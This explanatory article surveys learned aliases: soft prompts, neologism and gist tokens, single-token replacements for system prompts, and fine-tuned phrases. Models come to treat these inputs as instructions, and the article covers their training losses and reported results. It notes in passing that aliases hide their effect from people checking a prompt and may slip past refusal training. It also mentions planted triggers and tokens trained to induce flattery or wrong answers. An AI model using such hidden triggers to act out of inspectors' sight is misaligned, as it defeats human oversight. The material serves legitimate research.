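# Learned aliases: how tokens, images and soft prompts come to stand for instructions inside AI models

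## What does it mean for an input to stand for an instruction?

Large language models are programs that compute a continuation of the text they are given, and people mostly direct them with instructions in ordinary language, such as "answer in one sentence", "reply in French" or "do not give medical advice". Training can give the same effect to inputs that a human reader would not recognise as instructions. Such an input may be a new token, a nonsense phrase, an image, or a list of numbers that corresponds to no text. Researchers have no common name for these inputs and call them neologisms, soft prompts, gist tokens, behaviour-equivalent tokens or triggers, depending on how and why they made them. *Learned alias* is a descriptive label for any input that, through training, a model treats as it would a written instruction.

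Aliases are of interest partly because they can save computation. Developers often place a long standing instruction, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation, and the model has to process it each time. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces prompts of up to 3,000 tokens with one trained token. With a mathematics prompt of about 1,584 tokens, the wait for the first word of a reply fell by 28 to 59 percent, depending on the model. Aliases also matter for safety, because a person who checks a prompt can see what a written instruction asks for but not what an alias does. Developers also teach models what to refuse largely through requests in plain language, and this training may not carry over to aliases.

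### Inside a language model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. The network receives the token only as this vector, called its embedding. An embedding has 2,048 numbers in the version of Meta's Llama with one billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and 16,384 in the version with 405 billion (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*).

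The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. At each token position a running vector starts out as the embedding, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as the plain sum of the embedding and the output of all earlier layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

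$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{feed-forward}^{l}$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from one token's position to another's. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains that some of a head's weights determine which positions it copies from and others determine what it copies. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention heads can carry an instruction to the position where it is needed. In the prompt "What causes tides? Answer in one sentence", the request for brevity comes in the last few words, but it has to take effect perhaps thirty tokens later, where the reply either stops or goes on.

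After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An instruction affects the output by shifting these probabilities.

This arithmetic works on any input vector, whether or not it matches a real token. A soft prompt is one or more input vectors that researchers tune by gradient descent, which changes numbers step by step to lower a measure of error, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Fine-tuning continues the training of the weights themselves, so an ordinary phrase can acquire a new effect. Researchers have also planted triggers earlier, during pretraining on bulk text. Because retraining all the weights is expensive, many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and learns a small addition to them, built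 from pairs of narrow matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an addition of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A single new embedding in a model of that width has 4,096 adjustable numbers.

### A definition by behaviour

These methods leave their traces in different places, so a common definition has to rest on behaviour. Let *I* be a written instruction, *a* a candidate alias and *x* a query. The alias stands for the instruction if the model's possible responses have nearly the same probabilities given *a* and *x* as they have given *I* and *x*, and if this holds over many different queries. The average gap between the two is

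$$D(a, I) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid I, x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p'(\cdot \mid a, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

To compute it, we draw a query *x* and have the original model *p* write a response *y* with the instruction in its prompt. At each of the |*y*| tokens in the response, we compare *p*'s next-token probabilities given the instruction with those of the trained model *p′* given the alias instead, using the same preceding tokens for both. We then average over positions, responses and queries. With a soft prompt, *p* and *p′* share all their weights except the new embedding, while after fine-tuning their weights differ.

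The comparison at each position is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined for two distributions *P* and *Q* over the vocabulary as

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows large when *P* makes a token likely and *Q* makes it rare. In an invented example, a model told to "answer in one sentence" stops after the first full stop with probability 0.95 and continues with probability 0.05. If the alias gives 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.017. If the model has no instruction and stops with probability 0.02, the divergence is about 3.5.

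Dong and colleagues train their token against almost exactly this quantity. In *Prompt Baking* (2024), Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues use a closely related one to move a prompt into the weights, leaving no alias in the prompt. Both methods descend from context distillation, a term *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used for fine-tuning a model to behave as if it had been given a fixed prompt. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) extended the idea to many tasks at once by having the model predict the compressed tokens for a new task, which then needs no training run of its own.

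KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments changes what counts as a fault. In the form above, an alias does badly if it makes unlikely the responses that the instruction makes likely. With the order reversed and the responses drawn from the model under test, it does badly if it produces responses that the instruction would have made unlikely. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, prefer the reversed form for training. On medical questions, a Llama model with three billion parameters scored 59.4 percent with no prompt, 66.4 with the prompt, 71.0 after standard distillation and 76.3 after their method. Their method changes both the direction of the divergence and the source of the training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The results also show why accuracy is a poor substitute for *D*, since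 a model that scores nearly ten points higher than it did with the prompt no longer behaves as the prompt made it behave.

A small *D* means little without a baseline, since any input will pass if the instruction barely changes the answers. One natural baseline is *D* measured with the alias left out. Researchers who score some property of the answers can also report how much of the gap between default and instructed behaviour the alias closes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dong and colleagues report that the smallest Llama model solves 42.01 percent of the problems with no prompt, 43.57 with the full prompt and 42.97 with their token. The token therefore closes about three-fifths of a very small gap, though they report it as retaining 98.62 percent of the full prompt's performance. Their role-play results with the model Qwen3-4B are much more convincing, because the prompt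 raises the win rate, as judged by another model, from 38.75 to 94.50 percent, and the token raises it to 92.87.

### Fixed output, instruction effect, word-like use

Some inputs fall short of the definition and others go beyond it, so it helps to separate three grades, here called *fixed output*, *instruction effect* and *word-like use*. One harmless example illustrates all three: a token that is supposed to mean "answer in one sentence".

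An input has a fixed output if it makes the model produce one particular text whatever the query. Suppose someone trains the token so that the model always replies "The tides follow the Moon." A program that checks whether each reply is one sentence long would pass every reply, even though the model isn't answering the query. Inputs of this kind are easy to make. Kuratov and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained a separate input vector for each of many texts until the model reproduced that text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens at 99 percent accuracy, and for up to 792 tokens of random words.

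A vector trained to reproduce a text holds a great deal of information, but only about that text. Dong and colleagues trained a vector to reproduce a system prompt and then used it in place of the prompt. With the vector, Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.46 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 81.98 percent with the real prompt and 73.67 percent with no prompt. But on Qwen3-4B, the same kind of vector raised the role-play win rate from 38.75 to 52.24 percent, so a vector trained to reproduce a prompt's text can apparently also carry some of the prompt's effect.

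An input has an instruction effect if it changes responses to new queries in the way the written instruction would. *D* measures this grade. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made a real version of the one-sentence token for Google's small model Gemma-3-4B by training only the new token's embedding. Gemma's default replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. On 100 questions outside the training set, the token closed 98 percent of that gap, which implies an average reply of about two sentences.

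As the tides example shows, counting sentences is not enough to rule out a fixed output. The same researchers trained other tokens for topics such as islands or payments, and these provide better evidence. For these tokens, a judge model also scored whether the reply still did what the user had asked, and the average scores ranged from 1.56 to 1.93 out of 2.

An input has word-like use if it still works in sentences unlike those it was trained in. People can combine it with other words, negate it, ask the model what it means, and have the model reason about it. Hewitt and colleagues tested some of these uses with five tokens, including the one-sentence token. When training had used only one wording of the request, prompts that asked for two properties at once, such as a single sentence and flattery, closed 52 percent of the gap on average. Training on sixteen wordings, six of them negated,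 raised this to 76 percent.

Requests for a "not" answer scored 76 percent with the single wording and 89 percent with the sixteen wordings. These figures need caution because the score for negation is 100 minus the ordinary score, so a model that ignored the token and replied at its usual length would also do very well. Asking the model to describe a token gave mixed results. When asked for ten synonyms of the one-sentence token, Gemma explained that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then offered "no", "lack" and "absence". Reasoning about a token would require more. To judge whether a given haiku satisfies the request, for example, the model would have to treat the token as a topic instead of obeying it as a command.

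### Aliases and codewords

A prompt can also define a codeword, as in "when I write *blick*, answer in one sentence", and a capable model will comply. Anyone who reads the prompt can see what the codeword means, and deleting the definition removes the effect. A learned alias has its meaning in an embedding or in the weights, so it works without a definition in the prompt.

Training can improve a model's handling of codewords without creating any alias. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on classification tasks in which arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative". They assigned symbols at random from a pool of about 30,000 and tested with some 270,000 others, so no test symbol could have acquired a meaning during the tuning. The models became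 better at working out a symbol's meaning from examples in the prompt. On eleven new tasks without instructions or meaningful labels, the 62-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 50.5 to 60.3 percent.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the two routes. When they put ten examples of one-sentence answers in Gemma's prompt under a made-up word, asking for that kind of answer closed 71 percent of the gap, while the trained token closed 98 percent. Across five concepts, examples in the prompt averaged 46 percent and trained tokens averaged 101 percent. Gemma's small size probably explains much of this difference, because the far stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 86 percent with only examples in its prompt.

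### Patching, probes and steering vectors

The definition covers only outputs, so an alias can meet it without working through the same parts of the network as its instruction. Researchers use three tools to study whether the two share those parts.

Activation patching copies an internal activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest. For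 the one-sentence token, the saved run would contain the token, the other run would contain a neutral word in the same place, and the researcher would check whether a long answer becomes short.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Breaking one of two components changes nothing if either can produce the behaviour alone, and restoring one changes nothing if the behaviour needs both. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that results also depend on the prompts and the measure of success chosen, so a positive result is evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not a full account of how the model works.

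*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) finds a large body of evidence that many properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of activations. Probes and steering vectors both rely on this regularity. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect such a property while the model stays fixed. They might collect residual-stream vectors from prompts that ask for a one-sentence answer and from prompts that do not, fit the classifier, and apply it to a prompt that contains only the alias. Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded. The model may not use it, so researchers usually follow a probe with a causal test such as patching.

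A steering vector pushes the activations along a direction. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual recipe: take the difference between activations under contrasting conditions, and add it to the residual stream while the model runs. In symbols,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with instruction}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer, the bars denote averages over many prompts, and α sets the strength. Like a soft prompt, a steering vector need not correspond to any word. But a soft prompt takes up a position of its own at the input and passes through every layer, while a steering vector changes activations partway through. Since steering intervenes in the computation, it gives causal evidence where a probe does not. Even so, a vector that makes answers short need not be the means by which the instruction, or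 the alias, makes them short.

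## How can a single new token be trained to replace an instruction?

The lightest way to make a learned alias is to train a soft prompt, which can be a single input vector, without changing the model's weights. Lester and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as prompt tuning. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Progressive Cramming* that the results of prompt tuning get closer to those of training the whole model as models get larger. Gist tokens, which the model itself produces, followed in 2023. Kuratov and colleagues report that gist tokens achieve up to 26-fold compression with only a minor loss in performance.

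A vector of a few thousand numbers cannot teach a model very much. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) summarises theoretical work according to which the new task must not differ too much from those in pretraining, because the frozen weights must already contain the computations it needs. "Answer in one sentence" easily meets this condition. Specifying the behaviour we want is harder. Researchers have used example answers, definitions, the text of the instruction, and the model's own responses to the instruction, and the choice matters a great deal.

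### Learning from example answers

Neologism learning trains a new token on example answers. Hewitt and colleagues add one token, such as ~short, to the vocabulary and a row for it to the embedding table. The row starts as a copy of another word's embedding, such as that of "accurate" or "single", chosen to be unrelated to the concept the token will stand for. They build three training examples from each of 700 questions in LIMA, a collection of varied user requests.

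Every example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The prompt is a question followed by "Give me a ~short answer." The researchers produce the chosen response by giving a strong language model the same question with a plain instruction, in this case "Be as concise as possible." The rejected response represents the default behaviour of Gemma-3-4B, the model being trained. The plain instruction never appears in the training prompts, so the new token's embedding can acquire its meaning only from the responses.

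The loss function, called APO-up, is a variant of direct preference optimisation, a common method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. For any response *y* to a prompt *x*, let Δ be the amount by which training has raised its log-probability:

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training and $p_{\theta}$ is the model with the current embedding. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

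$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to changes. This follows the version in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who set β to 0.2. Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign before the old model's part of the first term, which looks like a misprint.

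The first term rewards a widening gap between the chosen and the rejected response. On its own, it would also reward making both less likely, as long as the rejected one fell faster. The second term prevents this by rewarding an increase in the probability of the chosen response. In an invented example, both Δ values are zero before training and the loss is about 1.39. If the chosen response gains 10 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 10, the loss drops to about 0.15. If the chosen response loses 10 and the rejected one loses 30, the gap is just as wide, but the loss rises to about 2.15.

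Over seven concepts, tokens trained with the APO-up loss closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between default and training behaviour, while tokens trained simply to make the chosen responses likely closed 70 percent. The two losses did about equally well on short answers and single sentences. But for a token meant to fill answers with the word "like", APO-up closed 103 percent of the gap and the simpler loss closed 30 percent.

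The table gives the APO-up results on 100 new questions. The last column follows from the others by arithmetic.

| Concept | Measure | Gemma's default | Training answers | Gap closed | Implied result with the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 36% | about 1,042 |
| Short text | words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 105% | about 55 |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | about 2 |
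| Frequent "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | about 9.3% |
| Flattery | judge's score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | about 8.7 |
| Refusal | judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | about 8.7 |
| Wrong answer | judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | about 7.8 |

The score is the change the token causes, divided by the difference between the training answers and the default. For short text, that difference is 787.1 − 90.1 = 697.0 words. A score of 105 percent means the token cuts about 732 words, which leaves answers of about 55 words, compared with 90.1 in the training answers. A score above 100 percent therefore indicates that the token has overshot, which counts as an error under the definition of an alias.

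The token for long text is the one clear failure, closing 36 percent of the gap. Most of the shortfall probably comes from Gemma rather than the token, since Hewitt and colleagues found that a written paragraph demanding exhaustive, digressive answers closed only 39 percent.

In these experiments, the two responses in a pair may differ in style as well as in the intended property, because a strong model writes one and the other reflects Gemma's habits. Training can encode both differences in the token. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, describes a possible example, in which the one-sentence token makes Gemma's answers terser in tone than directly asking for a single sentence does.

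The topic tokens avoid this problem and give the study's fairest comparison with a written instruction. The topics come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards given concepts, and Gemma itself wrote the chosen responses with a description of the topic in its prompt. An overall score out of 2 combines topic, fluency and relevance. For four of the five topics, answers with the token scored within 0.03 of the answers Gemma wrote from the description. The exception was payments and salaries, where the token scored 1.54 against 1.72, mostly because the answers strayed from the question. Without any mention of the topic, scores ranged from 0 to 0.4.

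### Rewording, negation and combination

People can rephrase a written instruction without losing its effect, but tokens trained only on the phrase "Give me a … answer" work less well in other phrasings. When Hewitt and colleagues tested five of their seven tokens, the tokens closed 101 percent of the gap in the training phrase and 75 percent in other phrasings. Training on the sixteen phrasings described earlier, generally for ten times as many steps, raised the result for other phrasings to 96 percent. For the six negated phrasings, the researchers swapped the responses, so the default answer became the chosen response to a request for a "not ~short" answer.

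They also noticed that training could make the new embedding an unusually long vector, so they tried penalizing its length. This raised the average over all their tests from 86 to 89 percent but cut the score for requests combining two tokens from 76 to 54, so it isn't an obvious improvement.

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tested negation in a way that does not reward a model for ignoring the token. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucination, a model's tendency to invent plausible falsehoods, and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then trained only the token's embedding, to make the paragraphs as predictable as possible for Llama-3.1-8B. The training included no example answers.

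On 1,000 factual questions, Llama invented an answer 28.7 percent of the time by default. With the instruction "Generate" followed by the token, the rate rose to 31.2 percent, and with "Do not generate" it fell to 21.9 percent. If the model had ignored the "not", the rate would have stayed near 31 percent. Both instructions also made Llama decline to answer more often than by default, so the mere presence of a strange token may explain part of the change. Correct answers also fell with the negated token, from 25.1 to 17.6 percent, so it did not make Llama more reliable.

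Putting all the definitions in the prompt gave nearly the same totals as the negated token, with 21.6 percent invented and 17.5 percent correct. But the two methods often produced different outcomes on the same question. Their agreement was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that a token and a text affect the model in the same way.

A token that controls a behaviour may still be useless as a name for it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) wanted tokens that could label unwanted behaviour during training, and ran a pilot on two small Qwen models. They tested whether a model could recognise a token's concept in new answers and consistently pick which of two answers showed more of it. Tokens trained only on requests like "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases, while tokens trained on questions about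 the concept, such as "Does this trajectory contain …?", passed almost every time. The pilot did not test whether the tokens could control behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the results above, but it shows that the form of the training prompts limits what a token can later do.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained three tokens together for competing properties. One token stands for a shorter answer, one for more numbers, and one for an answer to which Google's larger model Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The third property is hard to put into an English instruction. Some training examples used two or all three tokens at once, when the answer happened to have the corresponding properties.

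The alternative, putting five examples in the prompt, worked better for shortness alone, succeeding 92 percent of the time against 74 percent for the token. For the third property, the token succeeded 67 percent of the time and the examples 28 percent. When the prompt asked for all three properties, the harmonic mean of the success rates was 0.48 for the tokens and 0.39 for the examples. Joint training helped most where a plain instruction was hardest to write, though even there the combined result was mediocre.

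It is less clear whether separately trained tokens work together. Park and colleagues trained one token on the model Mistral 7B for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. When they used both in one prompt, the share of the gap closed fell from 95.5 to 84.5 percent for brevity and from 69.2 to 23.4 percent for child-friendliness. Berthon and colleagues report that separately trained tokens do combine, both on an artificial task of transforming digits and on Skill-Mix, a benchmark that asks for several language skills in one text. Their training data may explain the difference, because every example requires the target skill alongside a changing mix of skills the model already has.

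### Why reciting a prompt is not obeying it

Training on example answers suits a behaviour that someone can demonstrate. For a thousand-word system prompt, storing the text itself in the token seems more natural. This produces a text-reproducing vector like those described earlier, which Sastre and Rosá call a memory token in *Memory Tokens* (2025). During training, the token comes directly before the text that the model has to reproduce.

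A single token's vector has plenty of room for an instruction. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each hold 32,768 bits, in principle enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. But their record of 1,568 tokens comes from a test that supplies the correct preceding text at every step. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the experiment and let Llama-3.1-8B continue from its own output. Average accuracy fell from 99.96 to 40.44 percent, because errors tend to occur in the first two tokens and make the rest of the output go wrong. By lengthening the text one token at a time, they got perfect recitation of 1,438 tokens on average.

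Even perfect recitation does not produce a working alias, as the collapse in Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score showed. Part of the reason is that, during training, the token is always followed by the prompt's own text, never by a user's question, so the objective doesn't reward using the prompt to answer questions. Dong and colleagues add that the token combines the content of the prompt with an implicit order to recite it, which the real prompt lacks. For example, the prompt "You are a pirate" makes a model talk like a pirate, but the memory token trained on it inclines the model to produce the words "You are a pirate".

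Tarasov and colleagues show that such a vector does harm even when the original text is beside it. They put a memory token in front of the complete text of multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion on which guessing scores 25 percent. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.91 to 40.80 percent. On a harder test that required the model to write out its answers, compressing the prompt in this way left almost no valid answers, while a random vector did little damage. The harm therefore comes from the vector's optimised content, not from the presence of an unfamiliar input.

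They then tested which layers caused the damage by blocking the model's attention to the vector at chosen layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored accuracy on the questions but ruined the recitation. Doing so in the late layers, where the model attends to the vector most, changed little. The early processing that makes recitation possible therefore also disrupts the model's normal reading of the text.

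Many different vectors can also store the same text. Tarasov and colleagues started from one point, changed only the size of the training steps, and reached equally good vectors that lay farther from each other than from the starting point. Training a vector to make the model recite a text leaves most of the vector's other properties undetermined, including how it will make the model behave when someone asks a question.

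### Separating the content from the order to recite

Dong and colleagues build their behaviour-equivalent token around this diagnosis. They give the order to recite its own token, here called *r*, and train it once for each model on about a gigabyte of text. Whatever text $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ comes before *r*, the model should repeat it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{r} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid X, r, x_{<i})$$

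They then freeze *r* and introduce the token that will replace the prompt, here called *b*. If the prompt is $P = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$, the model should be able to reconstruct it from *b* followed by *r*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(s_j \mid b, r, s_{<j})$$

The real prompt followed by *r* gives the same result, so *b* takes the prompt's place and has to supply the content, while the command comes from *r*.

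The remaining part is distillation. The model receives the full prompt and a user's query *q*, and writes an answer $a_1, \dots, a_T$. The same model then processes that answer with *b* in place of the prompt, and training pulls its next-token probabilities towards the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{P}_t}{\tau}\right) \Big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{b}_t}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

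The vectors $z^P_t$ and $z^b_t$ hold the model's raw scores for each possible next token, with the prompt and with *b*, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Dong and colleagues set the temperature τ to 2, which flattens both distributions and gives less likely tokens more influence on the comparison. With τ at 1, the average over queries would be the quantity *D* from the previous section. The total loss is

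$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$$

Each training step computes both parts and changes only the embedding of *b*. The token *r* is not used after training. The method needs no human-written answers, and 100 to 180 user queries are enough. The researchers estimate that after about 481 uses, the token has saved as much computation as its training required.

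Their experiments that remove one component at a time support the design, with some surprises. In a role-play test on Llama-3.1-8B, answers with no prompt won 60.37 percent of comparisons. Reconstruction with *r* but no distillation won 19.45 percent, no better than an ordinary memory token, so separating out the order to recite does not help by itself. Distillation alone won 55.12 percent. Adding reconstruction with *r* raised that to 66.17, while adding the ordinary kind of recitation lowered it to 51.05.

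Distillation alone ended below the score with no prompt, which is odd because a vector with hardly any effect should at least have matched that score. Most likely, gradient descent started from a random vector and got stuck in a poor solution, and reconstruction helps mainly by leading it to a better one. The spread between runs supports this explanation. On school mathematics with the smallest Llama model, five runs that combined distillation with ordinary recitation scored anywhere from 6.98 to 41.09, while five runs of the full method all scored between 42.68 and 43.14.

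### How much of the prompt's effect survives?

Dong and colleagues report that the token retains about 98 percent of the full prompt's performance. By the same measure, using no prompt retains 74 percent on average. The table therefore also shows how much of the gap between no prompt and the full prompt the token closes for each of the eight combinations of model and task.

| Model | Task | No prompt | Token | Full prompt | Token ÷ full prompt | Gap closed |
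|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | role-play | 17.67 | 46.71 | 47.56 | 98% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | mathematics | 42.01 | 42.97 | 43.57 | 99% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | role-play | 41.77 | 66.51 | 65.42 | 102% | 105% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | mathematics | 70.19 | 74.37 | 74.32 | 100% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | role-play | 60.37 | 66.17 | 69.29 | 95% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 73.67 | 81.71 | 81.98 | 100% | 97% |
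| Qwen3-4B | role-play | 38.75 | 92.87 | 94.50 | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 69.97 | 83.15 | 82.42 | 101% | 106% |

On average, a single vector closes about 91 percent of the gap. Six of the eight results are strong. Of the two weak ones, the smallest Llama model's mathematics result is based on the very small gap already mentioned. The 65 percent for Llama-3.1-8B in role-play matters more. There the prompt adds 8.92 points and the token adds 5.80, though the token's total score is still 95 percent of the prompt's.

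The shortfall also appeared when Dong and colleagues had a Qwen model judge the same role-play comparisons in place of GPT-4o. By the Qwen model's scores, the prompt helped Llama-3.1-8B much more than it had by GPT-4o's, raising the win rate from 57.84 to 84.00 percent. The token reached 73.05 percent, which closes 58 percent of the gap. On Qwen3-4B, the token closed 95 percent of the gap by the same judge's scores. The experiments don't explain why the largest Llama model does worst.

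The claim that one token can replace 3,000 tokens rests on tests with Harry Potter dialogues, because the mathematics prompt is only about half that long and the role-play prompts have about 337 tokens. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the reference text less surprising. For a prompt of about 1,500 tokens containing two example dialogues, perplexity was 26.12 with the prompt and 20.27 with its token. They report no results for longer uncompressed prompts. Since perplexity was so much lower with the token, it probably encodes information about the dialogues that it gained from the training queries. That would make it a good task-specific vector but a less faithful copy of the prompt.

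### Tokens compared with LoRA

Park and colleagues compared training a single embedding with training many more parameters. They trained their two Mistral tokens and two rank-8 LoRA adapters on the same 1,030 questions and answers, with the same loss and learning rate. Each token has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and each adapter has 3,407,872. They tested everything on 300 other questions.

| Method | Average length, brevity test | Gap closed | Child-friendliness, 1–10 | Gap closed |
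|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 303.1 words | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Written instruction | 54.7 words | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Trained token | 53.0 words | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA adapter | 346.3 words | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Training answers | 41.2 words | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |

The adapter's average answer length is misleading because on some questions the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Its median answer length was 75.5 words, which closes 86.9 percent of the gap. The token still did better on both concepts. Training took 50 to 54 minutes per epoch for the tokens and 80 to 89 minutes for the adapters.

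This result suggests that an embedding is enough for a simple change of style, but it is not good evidence that tokens are better than LoRA in general. Both methods were trained with the same settings, and LoRA, with 832 times as many parameters, may well need a different learning rate or fewer steps. Park and colleagues say they did not look for the best LoRA set-up, and the runaway repetition suggests that theirs was a poor one.

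The written instruction, which needed no training, matched the token on brevity and clearly beat it on child-friendliness. A token offers little extra control when a sentence can express the request, but it can shorten a long prompt or stand for something nobody knows how to put into words.

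## How does fine-tuning a model's weights attach an instruction to an ordinary phrase?

Fine-tuning usually attaches an instruction to an ordinary phrase such as "blue kettle" by changing the weights in the model's layers, so that the model responds to the combination in a new way and, ideally, still treats the separate words as before. Changing the embeddings of the phrase's tokens would affect every other sentence about kettles or the colour blue. A new token has no earlier meaning, so researchers can put everything it should do into its embedding.

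Suppose developers want "blue kettle" to mean "answer in one sentence". They can teach this by demonstration, using training examples in which a question containing the phrase is followed by a one-sentence answer. They also need examples without the phrase, with answers of ordinary length, because otherwise the model may learn to be brief everywhere. Alternatively, they can teach it by definition, using documents which state that an assistant answers in one sentence when someone mentions the blue kettle. These documents contain no short answers. This is useful when developers would rather not show the behaviour, as with documents that define a token meant to quarantine unwanted behaviour.

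Both methods train the model to predict text, but the text differs. For a phrase *a*, a query *x*, an instructed answer *y* and a definition *d*, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{demo}} = -\log p(y \mid a, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{def}} = -\log p(d)$$

The demonstration loss directly trains the behaviour we want. The definition loss includes no answers to queries, so a model could memorise the documents perfectly and still reply at length when the phrase comes up. If the model does reply briefly, it is doing out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on facts or rules learned in training that are absent from the prompt.

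### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without showing it any German answers. Other chatbots were described as giving antonyms, wrong answers or a country's calling code. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model scored a point if it answered as that chatbot would.

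After training on 300 copies of each description, accuracy was at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. With paraphrases in place of the copies, accuracy reached 17 percent. Worked examples for three other chatbots helped only when the training data also included the paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrases matter so much. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a repeated sentence as a string of words, but can predict many versions of it more easily if it links the name to the task.

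Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new ways, but they were much worse at acting on them. The task was harder still when the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine two documents. The best model averaged 9 percent on this version, but GPT-3 models clearly succeeded in one case. With a certain prompt, they answered most test questions in German, although the prompt contained neither the word "German" nor the chatbot's name.

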